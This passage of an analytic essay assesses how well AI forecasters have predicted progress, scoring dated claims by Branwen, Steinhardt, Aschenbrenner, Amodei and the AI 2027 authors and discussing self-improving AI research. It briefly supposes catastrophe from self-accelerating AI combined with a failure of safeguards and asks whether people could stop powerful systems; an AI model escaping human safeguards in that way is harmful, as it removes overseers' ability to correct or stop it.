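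With the fastest estimate, a gain of 9% would already be enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining. Other uncertainties make that less likely. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. Gains in engineers' productivity also overstate the gain in research as a whole, because engineers' time is only one input. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but they think the gain per point is rising.

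Scaling research is mainly relevant to one of the three numbers, the 6.5, which comes from measurements of how ability rises with computing power. A person could have predicted GPT-4's error perfectly without having any idea how much a better model would speed up research.

The product could also rise above 1 and then fall again. If training requires two steps and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the other soon accounts for nearly all the cost. A program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity, since a lab has to train, test and deploy each new system.

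Epoch's combined benchmark scale might reveal an acceleration early. In simulations, its method reliably detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months. But the method could not show whether AI systems doing AI research had caused the doubling, and it would miss any ability the benchmarks don't measure.

### Separating the parts of a record

Forecasters can be right because they are well calibrated, are willing to follow trends, know how laboratories work, or have measured the slope of a particular trend. A change in the source of progress affects each of these advantages differently.

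The best evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Participants answered questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan from prison before April 2013. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status from one year to the next. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), on Tetlock's book about the project, gives a year-to-year correlation in accuracy of 0.65. At that correlation, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average in one year to be about 1.3 above average in the next, which means that some of the first year's lead was luck but most of it lasted.

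The questions also covered many subjects, so the skill was not limited to one kind of event. But *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* says the project put its top performers into elite teams each year, which probably helped them stay accurate. The tournament's time horizons were short, a few weeks to several months according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), so participants soon learned when they were wrong. People forecasting what AI will do in 2040 don't get frequent feedback, and *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, a study of COVID-19 predictions, notes that overconfidence depends on how often people get feedback and what kind they get.

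Skill doesn't always last even over short periods. *Human judgement forecasting tournaments* describes two small COVID-19 contests among public health practitioners in England, in which participants' scores in the first barely correlated with their scores in the second. Only nine people took part in both, so this is weak evidence against the much larger project.

General calibration would probably carry over after a change in how labs train models, because it doesn't depend on any theory of neural networks. But it isn't enough on its own, since superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no link between short-run accuracy and views about long-run risks. Someone who was right about scaling but gave no probabilities hasn't demonstrated calibration.

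Willingness to follow a trend also carries over, since a person can apply it to anything. Whether it helps depends on how quickly they notice that a trend has changed. A believer in scaling who moved from pretraining curves to reinforcement learning results when the evidence changed has a more useful habit than one who kept multiplying the size of the next model by a hundred. Both would have predicted the success of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so we can't use that prediction to tell them apart.

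Knowledge of how laboratories work may even become more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would need to estimate the feedback loop better, including how fast algorithms are improving, how laboratories divide their research budgets and what share of technical advances AI produces. AI companies can best measure these, so a current employee could have an informational edge on self-improvement. A former employee's knowledge will soon be out of date if research methods are changing quickly.

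The rate of progress carries over least reliably. A rate measured in pretraining is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning will add. A combined measure of ability can still keep rising at a similar rate if gains from new methods happen to replace those from old ones. Someone who predicted steady progress would then be right again, but would have understood its causes less well than the forecast suggested.

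### What success at scaling did not test

The best argument that the believers' record carries over is that they learned something general about learning systems. They saw that simple training methods, given enough computing power and suitable data, tend to produce skills that experts thought would need special designs. The evidence came from speech and images as well as text, and OpenAI Five had extended it to reinforcement learning. When reasoning models succeeded in 2024, believers could reasonably say that the lesson still held after a change of method. Sutskever still has this confidence. When Patel mentioned a difficulty with one training technique, he answered that it might be hard, "but nothing deep learning can't do".

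This argument is strongest for believers who said before September 2024 that training models to reason would pay off. For them, the success of reasoning models was a partly separate test, since pretraining could have worked even if reasoning training had failed. People who drew the general lesson afterwards deserve less credit. The lesson is also vague about timing and cost. Sutskever accepts it but also thinks today's models lack something important, so two people can accept it and expect very different things in the next five years.

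The argument against carrying the record over is that many current forecasts depend on premises unrelated to the original scaling bet. A forecast of self-improvement, for example, depends on how much improvements in AI speed up research. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously. Even if that happens, progress might not keep accelerating, because new ideas could become harder to find faster than AI improves.

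Economic forecasts need an assumption about how AI's abilities turn into output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise production across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate while broad ones improve slowly, especially if AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The executives may be slow to notice a change, but a correct forecast of benchmark scores doesn't show that they are wrong.

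Forecasts of catastrophe also depend on what powerful systems would do and whether people could stop them. Suppose a catastrophe requires very capable AI by some date, a self-sustaining acceleration, and a failure of safeguards. If we give these invented probabilities of 60%, 50% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is 9%. If we raise the first to 80% because of the believers' record on scaling, the chance of all three rises to 12%. Their record therefore affects the estimate, but most of the disagreement about catastrophe is probably about the other two numbers.

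People who expect slow progress also have to assume that past evidence will carry over. They may point out that ideas became harder to find in older industries, or that AI has had little measured effect on the economy so far, but both patterns could break if AI systems took over most research. The possibility of such a change therefore weakens both sides' evidence, and gives us no reason to trust people who were wrong about scaling more than people who were right.

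## How scaling believers' forecasts have fared since 2023

Forecasts that came due after GPT-4's release are a fairer test of the scaling believers than the earlier forecasts that made them famous, because we did not pick the believers for getting the later forecasts right.

An on-trend forecast says that AI systems will become more capable, or will do so sooner. An off-trend forecast is about something else, such as which products companies will release, how much customers will pay, what governments will do or which technique will win. Off-trend forecasts, along with exact dates and scores, are better evidence of an informational edge because extrapolating is not enough to get them right.

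### Branwen's list from 2022

In mid-2022, Branwen listed in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* what he expected over the next two years. He later added verdicts in brackets, some in 2025. The essay also links to an outside evaluation from October 2024, but the verdicts below are Branwen's own.

| Forecast | Type | Branwen's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will get around to generating music | On-trend | Two companies, Suno and Udio, did |
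| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models | Off-trend | Wrong |
| Neural networks will start to displace older methods for analysing tables of data | Off-trend | Largely true |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them | Off-trend | Not yet proven, and researchers stopped working on it |
| Models will keep learning naturally if developers keep training them | Off-trend | Supported by research, but not used in practice |
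| DeepMind's Gato, one model trained on many kinds of task, will have a larger successor | Off-trend | Unknown, because Google redirected the team |

Branwen did well on the general direction of progress. He expected AI to learn to generate video next, since the remaining difficulty was mostly the cost of computing, and companies have since released convincing video generators. He also suggested that automated mathematics might be close to a sudden improvement.

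Branwen called his forecast about large companies "the most important wrong prediction". OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months later, and its popularity frightened Google and others into releasing their own chatbots. Branwen doesn't feel bad about this, because nobody, including OpenAI's staff, foresaw how popular a slightly improved model with a convenient website would be. That is a fair excuse for not predicting ChatGPT, but he was still too confident, because he had written that the companies would be too afraid without suggesting that a surprise might change their minds.

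Branwen's most informative forecast was that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, would remain the largest dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every word. He based this on DeepMind's Chinchilla result. Someone extrapolating the growth in model size would have predicted the opposite. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters, which fits Branwen's forecast, but outsiders can't confirm it because the leading laboratories no longer publish the sizes of their models. DeepMind had published the Chinchilla result, so Branwen's advantage was that he took it seriously.

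Branwen gave no probabilities and left some forecasts without a verdict, including one that self-driving cars would make no major progress. A forecaster who chooses which of his own predictions to judge can unintentionally make his record look better or worse.

### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt's forecasts are easier to score. In July 2022 he published probability distributions for the best scores any AI system would achieve on MATH and MMLU by 30 June 2023, and explained his reasoning. Both results were well within the range he expected. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th.

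Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. He ranked the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament next, followed by its superforecasters. Users of Hypermind, another forecasting website, came last, even though they could revise their forecasts for a month after he published his. The MMLU result was far outside the range they thought likely.

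The tournament's participants had forecast scores for 2024, but Steinhardt was writing in 2023, so he compared their forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus instead of the actual results. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed a level that the superforecasters had thought only 5% likely to be exceeded. It gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the level that the experts had thought equally unlikely to be exceeded.

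Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. The best MATH score had risen by about 18 points. He attributed roughly 11 points to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data than the previous record holder, and roughly 8 to its training on worked solutions. He estimated a small loss from training on less mathematical text. He had predicted most of these causes, but he forgot that developers would use more data as well as larger models. For MMLU, he had correctly named general scaling as the main source of improvement.

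This is good evidence that Steinhardt understood what was driving progress, but weaker evidence that he had an informational edge. He made only two forecasts, about related benchmarks, and a public crowd did at least as well. Forecasters had also underestimated progress the year before, as had he by his own admission, and anyone could have learned from that mistake without a theory of scaling.

Private information would have helped much more than judgement. One participant in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest wrote that he skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

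### Aschenbrenner's dated claims

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes an unusual number of claims with dates. The table lists some of the main ones, quoted where the wording matters.

| Claim from June 2024 | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, will "fall in the next generation or two" | No exact date | Correct |
| A big technology company will reach annualised AI revenue of $100 billion | Mid-2026 | Too high |
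| "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to the Chinese Communist Party | June 2025 to June 2026 | Outsiders can't tell |
| "AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible" | End of 2027 | Open |
| The US government will start its own AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| American electricity production will grow by "tens of percent" | End of the decade | Open |

Aschenbrenner's clearest success is his GPQA forecast. According to Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the best model scored 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote his essay. GPT-5 later scored 88.4% and a newer Google model 94.3%, which is close to the highest score anyone expects. Dubach also credits him with foreseeing that models would improve greatly if they could think about problems for longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay, so it must already have been working on the method. Aschenbrenner had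 worked there until that spring. Dubach argues that even people inside the laboratories did not yet agree that this approach would work, but we can't tell how much of the forecast came from judgement and how much from inside information.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast of $100 billion was too high. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do*, gave $60 billion as the best figure anyone could claim in March 2026, and a commenter thought the true figure for Anthropic was about $20 billion. Revenue then grew very quickly, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, still about a third below Aschenbrenner's figure. A forecast about 50% too high, made two years ahead, is not a terrible error in a market growing this fast, but it would have been costly for a company that had planned its spending around $100 billion.

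Some of Aschenbrenner's claims are nearly impossible to score. His forecast of a leak, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), had a clear deadline, but a successful theft might stay secret for years. Dubach thinks Chinese companies caught up mostly by reading papers and working out how American models were made, not by stealing them. Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" is hard to score because of its wording. If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of that year, he can say that he called it only plausible, and if it does, readers will remember that he predicted it.

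Data centres supply the computing power for scaling, and Harris found investment in them running ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions. The largest single site, however, is far behind. Dubach says Aschenbrenner's argument needed AGI to arrive in 2027 or 2028 on a cluster using 10 gigawatts of power. In Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, the largest site in June 2026 used 0.95 gigawatts, and the largest expected at the start of 2028 would use about 1.7. Developers can train a model across several sites, so these figures don't rule out his date.

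Aschenbrenner's political forecasts did worst. He expected the government to bring the laboratories together in a national project, Congress to spend trillions, democracies to form a coalition and the United States to tighten its controls on chip exports. By May 2026 the first three had not happened, and the United States had loosened its export controls. Dubach argues that Aschenbrenner did better on computing power and electricity demand because they follow fairly regular trends, while elections and coalitions depend on a few people's decisions. That is plausible, although Dubach drew the distinction after seeing which forecasts had failed.

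*Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) sorted eight of the essay's major predictions into three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fall behind, leaving American companies with a lasting advantage. The scorecard puts the best of these models only three to six months behind the leading private ones. A reader objected that private companies still have a real lead, and the scorecard's author agreed that the claim about a lasting advantage was more open to argument.

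The three predictions marked "on track" have not yet come true, and they count as fewer than three separate tests because they include growth in computing power and in investment, which are closely related. The scorecard also warns that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, which biases any such list towards quantities and away from strategy. Harris's evaluation and the scorecard both relied heavily on Claude to gather and assess the evidence. Both evaluations disclose this, but using the same assistant makes them less independent than they look.

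### Amodei and other laboratory leaders

In 2023, Dario Amodei said that someone might talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human", according to a reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*. He said this "could happen in two or three years", which meant by 2025 or 2026. Many people would say that the models of 2026 meet this description, but some would have said the same about GPT-4 when he made the forecast. He didn't specify who would judge the conversation or what they would ask, so it would be hard to show that the forecast was wrong.

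Amodei's best-known forecast from 2025 was more precise. He said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. Even his own company, Anthropic, may have missed the deadline. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its products and systems in May 2026, eight months after the six-month window ended. Most other companies were probably further behind. The share did rise enormously, as Amodei predicted, but not as soon as he said it would.

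Several other people who expected rapid progress named dates that were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of that year his company would have AGI, which he defined as a program that could prove theorems as well as he could. His prediction was also false.

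These are on-trend forecasts, so the believers' mistakes were not limited to politics and business. McLau gave his forecast only a 60% chance of being right, so this one miss is weak evidence against him.

Other forecasters have been too cautious. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews forecasts made in mid-January 2026. By early March, its forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked clearly too low. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report, "Biological Anchors", made a similar mistake over a longer period. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* credits the report with getting the scaling hypothesis right, but calls its central estimate of AGI in the 2050s no longer plausible. The main error was in the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed was about 30% a year and which was later estimated at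 200%. That rate had little to do with scale, but the forecast date depended on it, so the date was wrong by perhaps decades even though she was right that scaling would work.

### How AI 2027's authors graded it

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo was already known for *What 2026 Looks Like*, a similar set of forecasts from 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* joked that he "got it all right", then listed exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not in mid-2024 as he had predicted, and the wave of AI-generated propaganda he had expected never arrived. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* found his technical claims generally more accurate than his claims about society, and concluded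 that he had underestimated what AI would be able to do.

That record is part of the reason people paid attention to *AI 2027*, so the new scenario is a better test of Kokotajlo than the old one. It tests his co-authors less directly. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman AI programmer was 2030, about three years later than in the story.

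The AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario's forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable forecast, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means the same pace and 0.5 means half as fast. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

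| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the team estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year in the real world covered about eight months of the story.

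The figure depends on how we combine the 15 forecasts. Seven were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. The team averaged within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Averaging by category makes sense because the seven computing power forecasts are far from independent tests. It also produced a lower figure, so it doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the scenario.

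The result also depended on which curve the team used to judge growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Against the curve it had originally published, the pace was 0.66. That curve contained an error, and against a corrected one the pace was 1.04. Readers judging the published forecast will use the lower number, while those judging whether the underlying model was sound may prefer the higher one.

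The grade for AI's effect on research speed was low for another reason. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project explained that the team had overestimated how much AI was already helping programmers in early 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had not yet published its experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025 the help had reached roughly the level the team had assumed at the start. The low grade therefore partly reflects a mistake about how much AI was helping in early 2025, rather than about how fast that help would grow.

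In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a working figure of about 75%. But the team had also removed some old forecasts, including the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, among them SWE-bench, one of the worst misses. The two estimates therefore cover different sets of forecasts, so we can't conclude from them that progress sped up.

The update also describes several off-trend failures. In the scenario, China brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but the team saw no sign of this. The scenario also has the leading American company protecting itself against sophisticated criminals, but the team doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard. The team's biggest error was about how important the public would consider AI. Its chosen survey showed no increase, although the team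 suspected that the survey was a poor measure.

Self-grading has advantages here because the authors know what they meant, published their calculations, and reported misses that few readers would have noticed. Descriptions are the hardest predictions to grade. The authors judged their claim that companies would find AI agents useful but unreliable "broadly accurate", but it is hard to say what would have made it false. They also admitted that some statements were already true when they published them. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that claims about whether a model is aligned, meaning that it really has the goals its developers intended, can't be graded until something goes wrong.

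Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of scaling, also graded his own forecasts and said he had got all seven for 2024 right. But they included "modest lasting corporate adoption" and "very little moat for anyone", which a friendly judge and a hostile one could easily mark differently.

The most important gap in the grading of *AI 2027* is that it doesn't compare the scenario with other forecasts. Actual progress at 65% of the predicted pace would be an impressive result for the scenario if other forecasts had been much further off, but a poor one if simply extending past trends had given 95%.

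### Short timelines and accuracy

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026), written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, compared people with different expectations on the same questions. It analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

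| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
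| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the benchmarks well but revenue and public opinion poorly. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of these ranges for SWE-bench but only 58% for revenue. These forecasters expected rapid progress but predicted only about half of the actual revenue, so believers in rapid AI progress do not always exaggerate its commercial effects.

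People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later, but their predictions were not more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, against +0.059 for the later group. Higher is better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A difference this small could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

This study is the most direct evidence available on whether people with short timelines forecast better, and it gives no reason to think they do. But it can't rule out a relationship. Nine in ten respondents expected human-level machines by 2040, so the study mostly compared people with short timelines to people with slightly longer ones. The five benchmarks were also related, so they may count as little more than one independent question. Only a large difference in skill would show up in one year of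 such data.

Groups that predicted much later dates have not clearly been proved wrong, because their main forecasts are still open. In spring 2026, the median member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. But the Institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. These results favour people who expected faster progress on benchmarks, though it is still unclear how gains on benchmarks will translate into the ability to do whole jobs.

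Dates for AGI are also hard to compare because people define it differently. *Futures of Intelligence* (Wesney, 2026) describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines doing every task and 2116 for fully automating every occupation. One forecaster can seem decades more sceptical than another just because the two answered differently worded questions.

Metaculus at least keeps the wording of each question fixed. Wesney reports that in February 2026 Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI", a system that passes a short list of tests, in February 2028. By late July they expected it in August 2028. Over the same months, their date for a more demanding "general AI" moved earlier, from July 2033 to October 2032. These changes don't show a steady shift toward either the believers or the sceptics, and a change in a forecast isn't a result anyway. Metaculus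 users have done well on the numerical AI questions that have resolved, with an average error score of 0.096, against 0.172 for someone who considered every answer in the allowed range equally likely. But the AGI questions people care about most have not resolved.

### What the counts allow

By a rough count, 12 checkable forecasts from Branwen, Steinhardt, Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *AI 2027* have come due. Four of the five on-trend forecasts were about right: Branwen's on generated music, Steinhardt's two and Aschenbrenner's on GPQA. The fifth, *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench, was much too high. Of the seven off-trend forecasts, only *AI 2027*'s on revenue was about right. Branwen was wrong about large companies, Aschenbrenner about revenue, Amodei about the share of code, and *AI 2027* about valuation, public opinion and China.

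That makes four of the five on-trend forecasts right, but only one of the seven off-trend ones. If the five correct results were distributed at random among the 12 forecasts, a split at least this favourable to the on-trend ones would happen about 5% of the time (36 of the 792 possible arrangements). However, the forecasts were not independent and were chosen with the results in mind, whereas this calculation assumes the opposite.

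The count also depends on a few judgment calls. The $500 billion valuation arrived only four months late, and a lenient judge could count that as correct. Adding Musk, McLau and Taelin would reduce the on-trend score to four out of eight. The difference between the two types also has an ordinary explanation. Companies publish benchmark results every few weeks, so forecasters have long series of scores to extend, but they have little data on how a government will react to a new technology.

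How other people did on the same questions is better evidence about an edge than a count of right and wrong answers. Of these 12 forecasts, only Steinhardt's two can be closely compared with a crowd's, and the crowd did slightly better.
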